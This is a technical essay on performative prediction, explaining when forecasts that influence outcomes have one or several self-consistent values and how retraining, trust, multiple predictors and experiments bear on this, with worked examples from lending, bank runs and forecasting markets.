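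| ε | Stable model | Successive models under retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 … |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 … |
| 1 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 … |
| 1.1 | −10 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 … |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15 … |

Above the threshold, retraining moves away from the only stable model, and taking small steps doesn't prevent this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider repeated gradient descent, which moves the parameters a little way downhill on the latest data after each deployment. They show that in this example it diverges for any step sizes if ε is above γ/β. If ε is below γ/β, it always converges with a suitable step size, provided that the stable model isn't on the edge of the permitted set.

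The stable model above the threshold also responds to shocks in the wrong direction. At ε = 2, raising the constant in the data from 1 to 1.1 makes the data higher under every model, but the stable model falls from −1 to −1.1.

As with the inflation announcement, the response is a straight line with no limits, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once unless the two are parallel. Limits can create more solutions. Suppose the parameter in the linear example must lie between −3 and 3, and that β = γ and ε = 2. Retraining then picks the permitted value nearest to 1 + 2θ. The model θ = −1 is still stable, but so are θ = 3 and θ = −3. At θ = 3, 1 + 2θ is 7, and the nearest permitted value is 3. At θ = −3, it is −5, and the nearest permitted value is −3.

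The two new models are stable but not accurate. At θ = 3 the data are at 7, and retraining returns the same model only because no permitted model is closer to 7. A forecast of a single probability can't be stable but inaccurate, because f(p) is always between 0 and 1 and the forecaster can always publish it. When f is steep enough to add solutions for a single event, as it is for the crowdfunding site, all the solutions are accurate.

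Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that restricting the parameters to a closed and bounded set guarantees at least one stable model at any finite sensitivity, provided the loss is continuous and convex.

### The direction of the influence

Like steepness, the sensitivity ε ignores the direction of the influence. In another example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a navigation service predicts from the weather how long a trip will take. If it predicts a short trip, more people take the route, and the trip takes longer. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in the sun and 10 minutes more in the rain, and each minute by which the prediction exceeds 30 shortens the trip by ε minutes. With ε = 0.5, the stable prediction for a rainy day is 36.7 minutes.

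Mendler-Dünner and colleagues keep ε below 1 here, but the response is self-defeating, so there is only one stable prediction however strong the influence. At ε = 2 that prediction is 33.3 minutes, but retraining overshoots it by more each time, as repeated revision did for the congested road.

### How cautious the threshold is in practice

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender, using real credit records for 18,357 people. They simulated the people's reactions by shifting three of the ten features in each record, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower the predicted risk of default. ε set the size of the shift. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was very large.

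The theorem covers very little of the range in which retraining worked. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated γ = 0.054 and β = 4.72 for this problem, which puts the threshold at about 0.011. They also ran the simulation at ε = 100, almost 9,000 times higher, and found a stable model by retraining until it converged. One reason for the gap is that γ came entirely from a small penalty added to the loss. The records probably supply much more curvature, but a worst-case calculation can't assume it. Convergence doesn't show that the model was the only stable one, since retraining could also converge if there were several.

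The simulations used the full distribution of data for each model, or one random record at a time. Real lenders have limited samples, and near the threshold they need many more records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study a lender that updates its model after each record. In their bound, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(γ − εβ)², so with β = γ = 1, an influence of ε = 0.9 requires about 100 times as many records as no influence. In their tests on simulated data, updating after each record worked better when influence was weak, and collecting many records before each update worked better when it was strong.

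### Measuring predictions instead of parameters

People usually respond to a model's predictions and never see its parameters. Two neural networks can have very different parameters and make nearly identical predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel therefore proposed in 2023 to define sensitivity by how much the data change when the predictions change. Khorsandi and colleagues build on their framework. They compare two data distributions by the chi-squared divergence, which takes the squared difference in each outcome's probability, divides it by that outcome's probability under one of the distributions, and adds up the results. The sensitivity condition is

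divergence between the two data distributions ≤ ε × (average squared difference between the two models' predictions).

Retraining contracts by the factor √ε·M/γ if the loss has curvature of at least γ in the prediction and a slope in the prediction of at most M. If this factor is below 1, only one set of predictions is stable, although many parameter settings might produce it. Khorsandi and colleagues removed a constant from an earlier version of the factor and constructed problems in which retraining converges no faster than the new factor allows. The theorem still requires the set of possible prediction rules to be convex, so that the average of any two rules is also available. Neural networks satisfy this only approximately.

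The new condition can be stricter than the old one. For a single event with squared loss, M/γ is 1 and √ε is at least twice the steepness, because the divergence divides by f(p)(1 − f(p)), which is at most a quarter. The invented bank, with f(p) = 0.06 + 0.4p, has a factor of about 1.7, so the new theorem doesn't apply, even though the steepness is only 0.4. The prediction-based condition is more useful for complex models, whose loss may be convex in the predictions but not in the parameters.

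Khorsandi and colleagues also show that if each new model is trained on an equal mixture of the last two rounds of data, retraining converges for factors up to about 1.155, under a slightly stronger sensitivity condition. A straight-line response with a slope of −1.1 shows why this could work. Ordinary retraining overshoots by more each time, but averaging the last two outcomes shrinks the error by about a quarter per round. With a slope of +1.1, there is no overshoot to dampen, and both methods diverge. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that the stable models are the same with or without the older data, so the mixture can't change how many there are.

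### Finding a stable model just above the threshold

Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether another method could find a stable model when plain retraining fails. They proved that when the factor εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. The result holds for squared loss and data that respond linearly, as long as the parameters are bounded. How far above 1 the factor has to be depends on the accuracy required. With a tolerance of 0.001, their proof needs a factor of up to about 1.07. A fast method exists if the factor exceeds 1 by only a tiny margin, proportional to the fourth power of the tolerance.

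One construction in their argument also bears on uniqueness. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the data respond as g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is small. Then g has the same fixed points as T, but its steepness is barely above 1 because g mostly copies x.

The same construction works for a single forecast. The symmetric crowdfunding response with k = 6 has a steepness of 1.5 and self-consistent forecasts of 7%, 50% and 93%. Blending 1% of it with 99% of the diagonal gives g(p) = 0.99p + 0.01f(p), which has a steepness of 1.005 and the same three self-consistent forecasts, 43 points apart. So no theorem based on steepness alone could raise the threshold even slightly above 1.

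The hardness results are about how much computation it takes to find a stable model, and don't determine how many there are. They also require at least two parameters. For a single event whose probability responds continuously to the forecast, a forecaster who can observe that probability can start by publishing 50%, then raise the forecast if the event is more likely than that or lower it if it is less likely, halving the remaining range each time. About ten trials find a self-consistent forecast to within a tenth of a percentage point, however steep the response is. If there are several, this method finds only one.

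### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by letting the lender choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. An algorithm is no-regret if its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They prove that, for any such algorithm, an equal mixture of all the models it has used so far is stable, up to an error that shrinks towards zero. This requires no limit on sensitivity, and D may even be discontinuous.

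If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm. The supervisor in the earlier example rescues any bank with a forecast of 50% or more, which cuts its chance of failing from 80% to 20%. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest round alternates between 80% and 20% forever. If the forecaster starts from 30% and retrains on the average of all past rounds, the next forecasts are 80%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 44%, 50% and 46%, and they approach 50%. About half the banks fail in the long run, so no fixed forecast would have done better on the same data. Each forecast is still off by about 30 points, as when the forecaster tossed a coin.

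The theorem ensures that a stable mixture exists and provides a way to find one, but there can be many stable mixtures even when there is only one stable model. For example, the response f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p has only one self-consistent forecast, 50%. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin for each bank and publishes either 0% or 100%. Then 5% of the banks given 0% fail, as do 95% of those given 100%, so the average squared loss is 0.05. The mixture is stable because the best single forecast for the same banks, 50%, has a higher loss of 0.25.

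Under squared loss, a mixture is stable when its average squared miss is no larger than the variance of the outcome probabilities it produces. Suppose the response is a rising straight line with slope s, and the mixture's forecasts have variance v. The outcome probabilities then have variance s²v, and the average squared miss is at least (1 − s)²v. If s is below ½, the miss exceeds the variance of the outcome probabilities unless v is zero, so the only stable mixture puts all its weight on the self-consistent forecast. If s is above ½, a mixture spread around that forecast can also be stable. The same comparison works for curves, so any steepness below ½ guarantees a unique stable mixture. For self-fulfilling responses, allowing mixtures lowers the steepness at which uniqueness can fail from 1 to ½.

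## What happens as more people trust the forecast and act on it?

As more people trust a forecast and act on it, the predictor's steepness can rise towards the threshold, which stays at 1, even if the event and the forecasting method don't change. If only a few analysts read a forecast of a bank's failure, it has almost no effect on the bank. If every depositor reads and believes it, the same forecast could start a run.

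### Reach, trust and effect

Steepness depends on how many people act on the forecast, how far they believe it, and how much their actions matter. Reach is the share of the relevant people who see the forecast and act on it. Trust is the weight they give it against their own information. Suppose a depositor with trust 0.6 would otherwise put the bank's chance of failing at 5%. After reading a forecast of 15%, she puts it at 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11%, and each extra point in the forecast would raise her estimate by another 0.6 points. The effect is the number of points by which the bank's chance of failing rises when everyone's estimate rises by one point. If trust and effect are the same for every reader and every forecast, then

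steepness = reach × trust × effect.

Suppose the effect is 2, because many depositors are close to leaving. If half of them act on the forecast and give it a weight of 0.6, the steepness is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6, and exactly one forecast is self-consistent. If the share who act and the weight they give it both rise to 0.9, the steepness is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, and a single self-consistent forecast is no longer guaranteed.

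Raising reach or trust alone may keep the steepness below the threshold of 1 when raising both would not. From a steepness of 0.6, raising reach to 0.8 gives 0.96 and raising trust to 0.9 gives 0.9, but doing both gives 1.44. Reach and trust can't exceed 1, so the steepness can pass the threshold only if the effect is above 1. If people's actions barely change the outcome, even a forecast that everyone reads and fully believes has only one self-consistent value.

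Using averages underestimates the forecast's influence when the people who trust it most also have the largest effect. Suppose half of the people who act on the forecast are large depositors with trust 0.9 and effect 3.6, and the other half are small depositors with trust 0.3 and effect 0.4. Average trust is still 0.6 and the average effect is still 2, so with a reach of 0.5 the formula gives a steepness of 0.6. The true steepness is 0.5 × (0.9 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 0.4)/2 = 0.84.

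### When only some people act on the forecast

Suppose two payment apps, A and B, do the same job, and new customers want whichever one other people have. A forecaster publishes the probability p that a new customer will choose A. A share t of the customers act on the forecast and choose A with probability s(10(p − ½)), where s is the logistic function. The others ignore it and are equally likely to choose either app. The response function is

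f(p) = (1 − t)/2 + t s(10(p − ½)).

A forecast of 50% is always self-consistent. The curve is steepest there, with a slope of 2.5t, which reaches 1 when t = 0.4.

| Share who act on the forecast | Steepness | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 1.13 | 38%, 50%, 62% |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 24%, 50%, 76% |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 12%, 50%, 88% |

The customers who act on the forecast respond the same way in every row. Only their share changes, and the customers who ignore the forecast dilute their influence. Once that share passes 0.4, the accurate forecasts separate quickly, and at 0.45 the highest and lowest are already 24 points apart.

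The critical share depends on how the customers who ignore the forecast choose. If 60% of them choose A, two more self-consistent forecasts appear only when t reaches about 0.6. Both first appear near 37%, when a forecaster who has kept revising the forecast as t grew is publishing about 81%. As with the tilted crowdfunding campaigns, the forecaster cannot tell from the published forecast that the other two exist.

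### Why private information protects uniqueness

How much people trust a forecast depends partly on what else they know. An estimate's quality can be measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If a depositor's own estimate has precision αx, the public estimate has precision αz, and the errors are normally distributed (bell-shaped), the best weight to put on the public estimate is αz/(αx + αz).

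Economists have studied the consequences for bank runs and currency crises in a model called the regime-change game. *Crises and Prices* (2006), by Angeletos and Werning, sets out the standard version, which builds on work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. In the bank example, the bank fails if the share of depositors who withdraw exceeds the bank's strength, θ. A depositor who withdraws gains 1 − c if the bank fails and loses c if it survives, so withdrawing is the better choice if the chance of failure is above c. If everyone knew θ exactly and it was between 0 and 1, a run by all the depositors and no run at all would both be equilibria.

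In the game, nobody knows θ. Each depositor has a private estimate with its own error, and everyone sees the same public estimate z. (The public estimate is a forecast of the bank's strength and not of its chance of failing.) Suppose depositors expect the bank to fail whenever its strength is below some level θ*. That expectation determines who withdraws, and so determines how weak a bank has to be to fail. The expectation is correct if

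θ* = Φ(Rθ* + K), where R = αz/√αx.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and K collects the terms that don't depend on θ*. This is a fixed-point equation with θ* in place of the forecast. The steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π), so the steepest slope of the right-hand side is R/√(2π). There is exactly one solution for every public estimate if and only if that slope is at most 1, which means

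αz/√αx ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

For example, suppose c is ½ and the public estimate of the bank's strength is 50%. If the private and public errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5, both precisions are 4. Then R = 4/2 = 2, the steepest slope is 0.80, and there is one equilibrium, in which the bank fails if its strength is below 50%.

Suppose the forecaster improves, so that the public error's standard deviation falls to a third. The public precision is then 9, R = 9/2 = 4.5, and the steepest slope is 1.80. There are now three equilibria, in which the bank fails if its strength is below about 1%, 50% or 99%. A bank with a strength of 30% survives in the first and fails in the other two. A second forecaster who predicted whether this bank would fail could be right with either answer, depending on which equilibrium depositors expected.

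Better private information can restore uniqueness. If the private error's standard deviation falls to 0.25, the private precision is 16, so R = 9/4 = 2.25 and the steepest slope is 0.90. Angeletos and Werning explain that private information anchors each person's behaviour and makes it harder to predict anyone else's. A depositor with a good private estimate relies on it, and she knows that the others rely on theirs, which she can't see. A public estimate makes the others' behaviour easier to predict, because she knows what they have read.

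When private information is far more accurate than public information, a person whose estimate is right at the cutoff for acting treats every possible share of other people acting as equally likely (Morris and Shin 2000, *Global Games*). A depositor at the cutoff therefore puts the chance that withdrawals exceed the bank's strength, θ, at 1 − θ. She is indifferent when this chance equals c, so the only self-consistent expectation is that the bank fails if θ is below 1 − c.

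Trust alone doesn't determine whether there is one equilibrium. In the first case, depositors should give the public estimate a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. If both standard deviations halve to 0.25, the weight is still 50%, but both precisions are 16, R is 4 and the steepest slope is 1.6. Trust is unchanged, but the effect in the breakdown above is larger because more accurate estimates are closer together, so a small change in what depositors expect leads more of them to change their decisions at once.

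Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, shows when multiple equilibria return as public and private information both become perfect. They return if the variance of the public error shrinks faster than the standard deviation of the private error.

The exact limit depends on the game. In an investment game that Morris and Shin analyse, the largest R that guarantees one equilibrium is between 2.51 and 3.54, depending on which information is more precise. These models assume that people know how accurate everyone's information is and reason flawlessly about one another, so the figures illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size.

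### Forecasts made from people's own information

Private information stops protecting uniqueness when the public forecast is built from it. Angeletos and Werning add a market to the game, in which people trade an asset before deciding whether to act. The asset's payoff depends on θ, so its price combines what the traders know and serves as a public estimate. They find that the price's error has standard deviation

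σp = bσx²,

where σx is the standard deviation of the private errors, and b is larger when traders are more cautious or the supply of the asset is more erratic. As private information improves, the price improves even faster, because better-informed traders bet more heavily on what they know.

Suppose b = 1 and σx = 1. The private estimates and the price both have precision 1, so R = 1 and there is one equilibrium. If σx halves to 0.5, the price's standard deviation falls to 0.25 and its precision rises to 16. The square root of the private precision is 2, so R = 16/2 = 8, which is above the limit of 2.51. If the public estimate had instead come from an outside expert and kept its precision of 1, R would have fallen to 0.5.

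Angeletos and Werning also consider an asset whose payoff depends on how many people act. For the bank, this could be a share that pays more if fewer depositors withdraw. A high price then reassures depositors, so few withdraw, and the high payoff justifies the price. A low price can be self-consistent in the same way. The price is now a forecast with several self-consistent values, although depositors have only one best choice at any given price. This can also happen without a market, if depositors see a noisy public signal of how many others are withdrawing.

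The result depends on how the price combines the information. If the asset's payoff is only loosely related to the bank's strength, the price always contains some error, and very accurate private information makes the equilibrium unique again. Even with such an asset, Angeletos and Werning find a range in which better private information makes multiple equilibria more likely.

A forecast based on depositors' own transactions would probably be more like this price than like an outside expert's opinion. Improving the data people provide would also improve the forecast they all read, and the second improvement could matter more.

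### Trust that accuracy earns

People tend to trust a forecaster with a good record, but if the response is self-fulfilling, influence can improve the record. When the outcome rises in a straight line with the forecast, a forecast 10 points from the self-consistent one misses the outcome by 8 points if the slope is 0.2, but by only 1 point if it is 0.9. The forecaster's judgement is equally poor in both cases, but the record looks better as trust grows, which gives people a reason to trust the forecaster more.

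Suppose reach is 0.9, the effect is 2 and trust starts at 0.3, so the steepness is 0.54. Each year of accurate forecasts closes a fifth of the gap between current and complete trust. Over three years, trust rises to 0.44, 0.55 and 0.64, and the steepness rises to 0.79, 0.99 and 1.15. The forecasts stay accurate after the steepness crosses the threshold, so trust keeps growing. When 60% of customers act on the payment-app forecast, for example, a forecaster who always publishes 24% and one who always publishes 76% would both have excellent records.

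A good record therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from knowledge and how much from influence. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, the law professor Saul Levmore (2026) argues that the skill of gifted investors and other "oracles" can be properly tested only if people ignore the prediction or don't know about it, unless the event would have happened anyway. He suggests that predictors make their forecasts in secret. This would test the baseline forecast, which requires knowledge of the bank but not of how depositors react to a published number. A forecaster could pass this test and still publish a number that proves wrong, or fail it and have a good public record.

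Trust can also grow because people's own information gets worse. If depositors rely on the forecast and stop following the bank's accounts, their private precision falls. In the first numerical case, where public precision is 4, a fall in private precision from 4 to 1 raises R from 2 to 4. This creates several equilibria even though the forecast has not improved.

In *Knowing What Others Know*, Hellwig and Veldkamp find that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, while people who want to act differently prefer different information. In a bank run, a depositor would want to read the forecast that other depositors read, even if a less popular one was equally accurate. An already popular forecast would therefore gain more readers. They also show that the choice of information can itself create several equilibria.

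If the response is self-defeating, growing trust makes the same forecasting error look worse, because the outcome moves further away from the forecast. With a slope of −0.9, a forecast 10 points from the self-consistent one misses by 19 points. This gives people a reason to trust the forecaster less, which could limit a self-defeating predictor's influence while a self-fulfilling predictor's influence keeps growing.

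### Which warning signs appear, and when do they fail?

As the slope at a self-consistent forecast approaches 1, shocks move the forecast more and repeated revision takes longer to settle. In the payment-app example, when 20% of customers act on the forecast, a small shock moves the self-consistent forecast by twice the shock's size, and four revisions reduce a 5-point error to less than half a point. At 30%, the shock is multiplied by 4 and the same correction takes eight revisions. At 38%, just below the critical share of 40%, the shock is multiplied by 20 and the correction takes 42 revisions. A forecaster who saw both figures rising would have good reason to suspect that the threshold was near.

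People may also start to react more strongly to public news than to private news. Morris and Shin measure this with the publicity multiplier, which is the change in a person's private news needed to offset a change in public news, divided by the change that would be needed if only the accuracy of the news mattered. In their investment game, if the private and public errors have the same standard deviation, the largest value of the multiplier is about 2 when that standard deviation is 1, almost 5 at 0.5, and about 28 at 0.35. Several equilibria become possible below about 0.33.

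Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, as evidence that publicity matters in practice. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach such a large audience. Chwe found that the ones who pay this premium sell things that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers and beer, while makers of products like batteries don't pay it. Morris and Shin call this an indirect test, and it relies on Chwe's judgement about which products belong in each group.

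These signs can fail, for example when an event leans one way, as the tilted crowdfunding campaigns did. Volatility at the published forecast can then drop before other self-consistent forecasts appear.

The signs also disappear soon after the threshold. In the evenly balanced case, the slope is 0.75 at the 50% forecast when 30% of customers act on the forecast, but about 0.39 at the 24% and 76% forecasts when 60% do. Forecasts would fluctuate less and settle faster than before the threshold, so a forecaster who started measuring late could conclude that influence was weak. The forecaster could also miss the volatile period if adoption jumped from 30% to 60% at once, perhaps because a phone maker installed the forecast on every new phone.

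Volatility also doesn't prove that there is more than one equilibrium. Angeletos and Werning show that more accurate information can make the outcome more sensitive to irrelevant shocks, such as random changes in the supply of an asset, even while there is still only one equilibrium. It can also make the asset's price more volatile.

### Several weak predictors

Many predictors may forecast the same thing, and the outcome responds to all of them. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, give the example of mapping apps whose forecasts of travel times together determine how long trips take. They extend the theorem about retraining to several predictors. Let εᵢ be the sensitivity of predictor i's data to a change in all the predictors' models together, and let βᵢ and γ describe the loss functions, as they did for the lender. If

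√(Σ (εᵢβᵢ/γ)²) < 1,

there is exactly one set of models that is stable for everyone, and retraining converges to it. The proof again shows that retraining is a contraction and applies Banach's theorem.

When n predictors forecast the same outcome, each may move it by up to e for every unit its forecast changes. If they all change their forecasts by one unit together, their influences add up and the outcome moves by up to n × e. With squared loss, the condition for having only one self-consistent forecast is therefore n × e < 1.

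Suppose several forecasters publish the chance that an event will happen, and the response is

f = s(1.2 × the sum of (pᵢ − ½)),

where pᵢ is forecaster i's number. Each forecaster's influence has a steepness of at most 0.3, far below the threshold. With three forecasters the total is 0.9, and the only self-consistent list has all of them publishing 50%. With four the total is 1.2, and they can all be accurate at 17%, at 50% or at 83%.

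None of the four would notice this by testing their own influence. If one forecaster varied their number slightly while the others kept theirs fixed, the outcome would move by at most 0.3 points for each point of change. Given what the others publish, each forecaster has only one accurate number. That number is 83% when the others all publish 83%, and 17% when they all publish 17%. To find the other solutions, the forecasters would have to change their numbers together.

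Another forecaster doesn't necessarily add to the total. If a fifth forecaster only attracts readers from the other four, the combined reach and the steepness stay the same. The total grows if the new one reaches people who had ignored forecasts, or if readers trust forecasts more when they see several that agree.

If many services use the same underlying model, their agreement is no evidence that the model is right. Suppose ten apps each reach 8% of the relevant people, who give the forecast a weight of 0.7, and the effect is 2. Each app has a steepness of 0.08 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.112, so an audit of any single app would find little influence. But if all ten get their forecasts from one model, a change in the model changes every app's forecast, and the model's steepness is 1.12.

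The apps also share the model's mistakes. If ten independent forecasts are each typically off by 5 points, their average is typically off by about 1.6 points, because the errors partly cancel. Ten copies of one forecast all have the same error, so the public responds to the full 5 points.

Farina and Perdomo also extend their result about mixtures to several predictors, such as navigation apps or advertising platforms that compete for users' attention. Their proof is essentially the same as for one predictor and again requires no limit on sensitivity, but it guarantees only a stable mixture of models, which is weaker than a single accurate forecast.

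When influence is self-defeating, adding predictors makes the stable models harder to find but doesn't create new ones. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study predictors that forecast the same quantity, such as hedge funds that forecast a price. Each predictor pushes the outcome away from its own forecast, by an amount that could represent a fund's capital. However large the sum of these amounts, which they call the collective influence, there is exactly one stable set of models, as long as the predictors use no redundant data. This set also has the lowest total loss.

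Whether the predictors reach those models depends on how quickly they learn. In Piliouras and Yu's analysis, each predictor repeatedly adjusts its model to reduce its latest error. If the adjustments are small enough for the given collective influence, the predictors converge to the stable models. For any fixed size of adjustment, however, a large enough collective influence can make the process chaotic. From many pairs of starting points, the models' paths then repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. In some settings, any fixed size of adjustment always leads to chaos once there are enough predictors.

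An observer could easily mistake these erratic forecasts for jumps between several self-consistent forecasts. Setting the forecasts by hand to different starting values and then leaving them alone would help tell the two apart. If there were several stable solutions, the forecasts would settle at different values depending on where they started, whereas in a chaotic market they wouldn't settle.

### Oracles that defeat their own forecasts

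In his essay, Levmore asks whether a famous investor's predictions tend to come true or undermine themselves. His main example is Warren Buffett, whose company, Berkshire Hathaway, outperformed the stock market for decades. When Buffett buys a company's stock, other investors copy him and the price rises, so his prediction is self-fulfilling at first. If that company's earnings later disappoint, the price falls again.

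Self-negation, Levmore's term for a self-defeating response, can occur when a prediction changes how much money a business has to invest. Suppose Buffett announces that he is avoiding private equity (funds that invest in companies without a stock-market listing) because it is risky and overvalued, and his followers withdraw their money. The funds have less to invest, so they choose only the best companies on their lists. Their average return then rises, which makes Buffett's prediction of poor returns less accurate.

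Suppose the funds can choose among ten companies, with returns of 14%, 13%, 12% and so on down to 5%, and they buy the best ones first. Suppose also that a forecast of 9% from the oracle brings in enough money for five companies, and each extra point brings in enough for one more. A forecast of 9% then leads to an average return of 12%, while a forecast of 14% brings in enough for all ten companies and leads to an average return of 9.5%. The only accurate forecast is 11%, which brings in enough for seven companies with an average return of 11%.

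There is only one accurate forecast because the response is self-defeating. Levmore doesn't discuss how many accurate forecasts there are, but if he is right that influential oracles can be self-negating, more influence wouldn't create more accurate forecasts. He expects self-negation to disappear as investors gain experience with the oracle's predictions, until both the oracle and the market are right. That would require the oracle to publish the self-consistent forecast, or something close to it.

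Levmore also thinks that self-negation could damage a good oracle's reputation, since investors who saw private equity recover might wrongly decide that Buffett was a poor predictor. While they believed this, the oracle would reach fewer people and be trusted less, which would reduce the steepness.

The evidence for this account is thin. Levmore offers reasoning and examples, acknowledges that such theories are hard to test, and says it is often difficult to know whether self-negation is more likely than self-fulfilment. The private-equity example works only if the funds are good at ranking companies. If they chose at random, having less money wouldn't improve their average return.

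His two examples also work over different periods. Copying raises a stock's price within days, while a shortage of money takes years to improve a fund's returns. If enough people copied the oracle, several different forecasts of next month's price could each be accurate, but only one forecast of the ten-year return would be.

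## How strong is the influence of real predictors?

To find out how steeply outcomes respond to forecasts, a forecaster has to know what would have happened if a different forecast had been published. Ordinary records of forecasts and outcomes usually can't show this, however many there are.

### Why ordinary records don't reveal the steepness

Suppose a rating service publishes a failure probability for each of thousands of small firms. It calculates the forecast from a debt score x between 0 and 1, using the rule p = 0.1 + 0.5x. Years of records show that firms fail at exactly the forecast rate. All of these explanations fit the records perfectly:

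- The forecast has no influence, and a firm's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.5x.
- The forecast has a steepness of 0.5, and the chance is 0.05 + 0.25x + 0.5p.
- Debt has no effect of its own, and the chance is simply p, so whatever the service publishes comes true.

The explanations disagree only about what would happen if the service gave a firm a different forecast from the one it assigns to that firm's debt score, which it never does. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem is general. If a model always gives the same forecast to cases with the same features, and nothing else is known about how the outcomes arise, data collected under that model can't identify the forecast's effect. In their simulation with census income records, a model that received the published predictions as an extra input did worse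 under a new predictor than one without that input, because it couldn't separate the predictions' effect from the features' effect.

### Varying the forecast at random

The service could break the link between debt and forecast by adding random noise to each forecast before publishing it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this identifies the effect of every forecast that a firm of a given kind had some chance of receiving. With noise of a few points, the service can therefore estimate the slope only near today's forecast, and a low slope there doesn't rule out other self-consistent forecasts.

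In a fuller test, the service would publish forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, giving each of the eleven forecasts to 5,000 similar firms chosen at random. The slope between neighbouring levels, which is the difference in failure rates divided by 0.1, would then have a standard error of at most 0.1. Testing forecasts 2 percentage points apart with the same precision would take 25 times as many firms at each level.

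Each slope measured this way is an average over the gap between two levels, but the guarantee of a single self-consistent forecast depends on the largest slope. For the hospital with a treatment cut-off at 50%, publishing 40% and 60% would give an average slope of 0.2, even though the response jumps in between. No finite set of levels can rule out such a jump, so the service has to assume a limit on how sharply the curve bends. If the slope changes by at most C per unit of forecast, the largest slope between two levels a distance w apart is at most Cw/2 above the average. With C = 2 and levels 10 points apart, Cw/2 is 0.1. If the steepest measured slope were 0.6, adding 0.2 for two standard errors and 0.1 for the bend would give an upper limit of 0.9. Reaching this limit takes 55,000 firms, and C is still partly a guess.

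Pooling different cases can also hide steep responses. If hospitals set their cut-offs anywhere between 45% and 55%, the survival rate for all their patients together rises with the forecast at a slope of only 0.4. But each patient at a hospital with a cut-off between 48% and 52% still has two accurate forecasts.

The forecaster also has to randomise at the right level, because showing each depositor a different number would measure how individuals react but miss the effect of a whole city reading the same warning. Decision makers can adapt to the design of the experiment, which changes how they respond to predictions and so biases the measured effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) studies this with simulated judges, comparing experiments that attach predictions to the same cases but divide those cases differently among the judges.

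Many forecasters couldn't run these experiments anyway. Publishing a 60% chance of failure could ruin a sound firm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender's random predictions would mean random interest rates, which lending regulations don't allow.

### Substitutes for an experiment

Some deployed systems provide a partial experiment by accident. If a lender sorts applicants into "high risk" and "low risk", people just above and just below the boundary are nearly alike but receive different predictions, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of the label at that boundary. Extending this estimate to other applicants requires assuming that the effects of the features and the prediction add together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using such estimates mainly to judge small changes to a model.

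Replacing a model can also be informative. Suppose the outcome is a quantity, such as the length of a trip, and it responds to the forecast along a straight line with slope s. A predictor that was optimal under the old model then gets worse under the new one. For squared loss, the bounds that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues derive imply

extra loss = s² × the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts.

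For example, if the two models' forecasts have a root-mean-square difference of 5 minutes, the average squared difference is 25. If the old predictor's squared error rises from 16 to 20, then s² = 4/25 and the slope has size 0.4. The formula gives only the size of the slope, not its sign, and it fails if anything else changed at the same time, such as roadworks starting.

Another option is to predict the response without measuring it. The effect of publishing a forecast of 50% instead of 40% is a treatment effect, like that of a drug or a subsidy. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests language models on such effects by pairing descriptions that researchers registered before running their studies with the results they later reported. At one stage of the selection, 37 of the 39 papers had some form of randomised design. A model's forecast can't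 influence a study that has already finished, so the test measures only forecasting skill. A model that did well might be able to estimate how steeply outcomes respond to its forecasts before publishing any, although the effects in the test come from ordinary economic programmes and not from forecasts.

When a forecaster retrains on outcomes that its earlier forecasts influenced, the usual margins of error are too small. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how errors carry over from earlier rounds. For a single forecast with slope s, each round's error is its own sampling error plus s times the previous round's error. If each round's sampling adds a variance of v, the total variance settles at v/(1 − s²), which is 1.3v when s = 0.5 and 5.3v when s = 0.9. A standard 95% interval, which accounts only for the latest round's sampling error, would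 then contain the self-consistent forecast about 91% of the time when s = 0.5 and 61% when s = 0.9.

Gao and colleagues correct for this by deploying slightly altered models and estimating how the data shift. They tested the method on simulated data, on data based partly on a real education study, and on a system that chooses between language models. Their confidence region is for a stable model that retraining approaches, so it can't show whether other stable models exist.

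### How far can a firm move its users?

It is easier to measure how much a predictor can change than how steeply it does so. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in its users' data that any action available to the firm could cause:

P = the maximum, over actions a, of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and zₐ(u)].

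Here z(u) is the user's current data, such as hours spent watching videos, and zₐ(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action a. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P.

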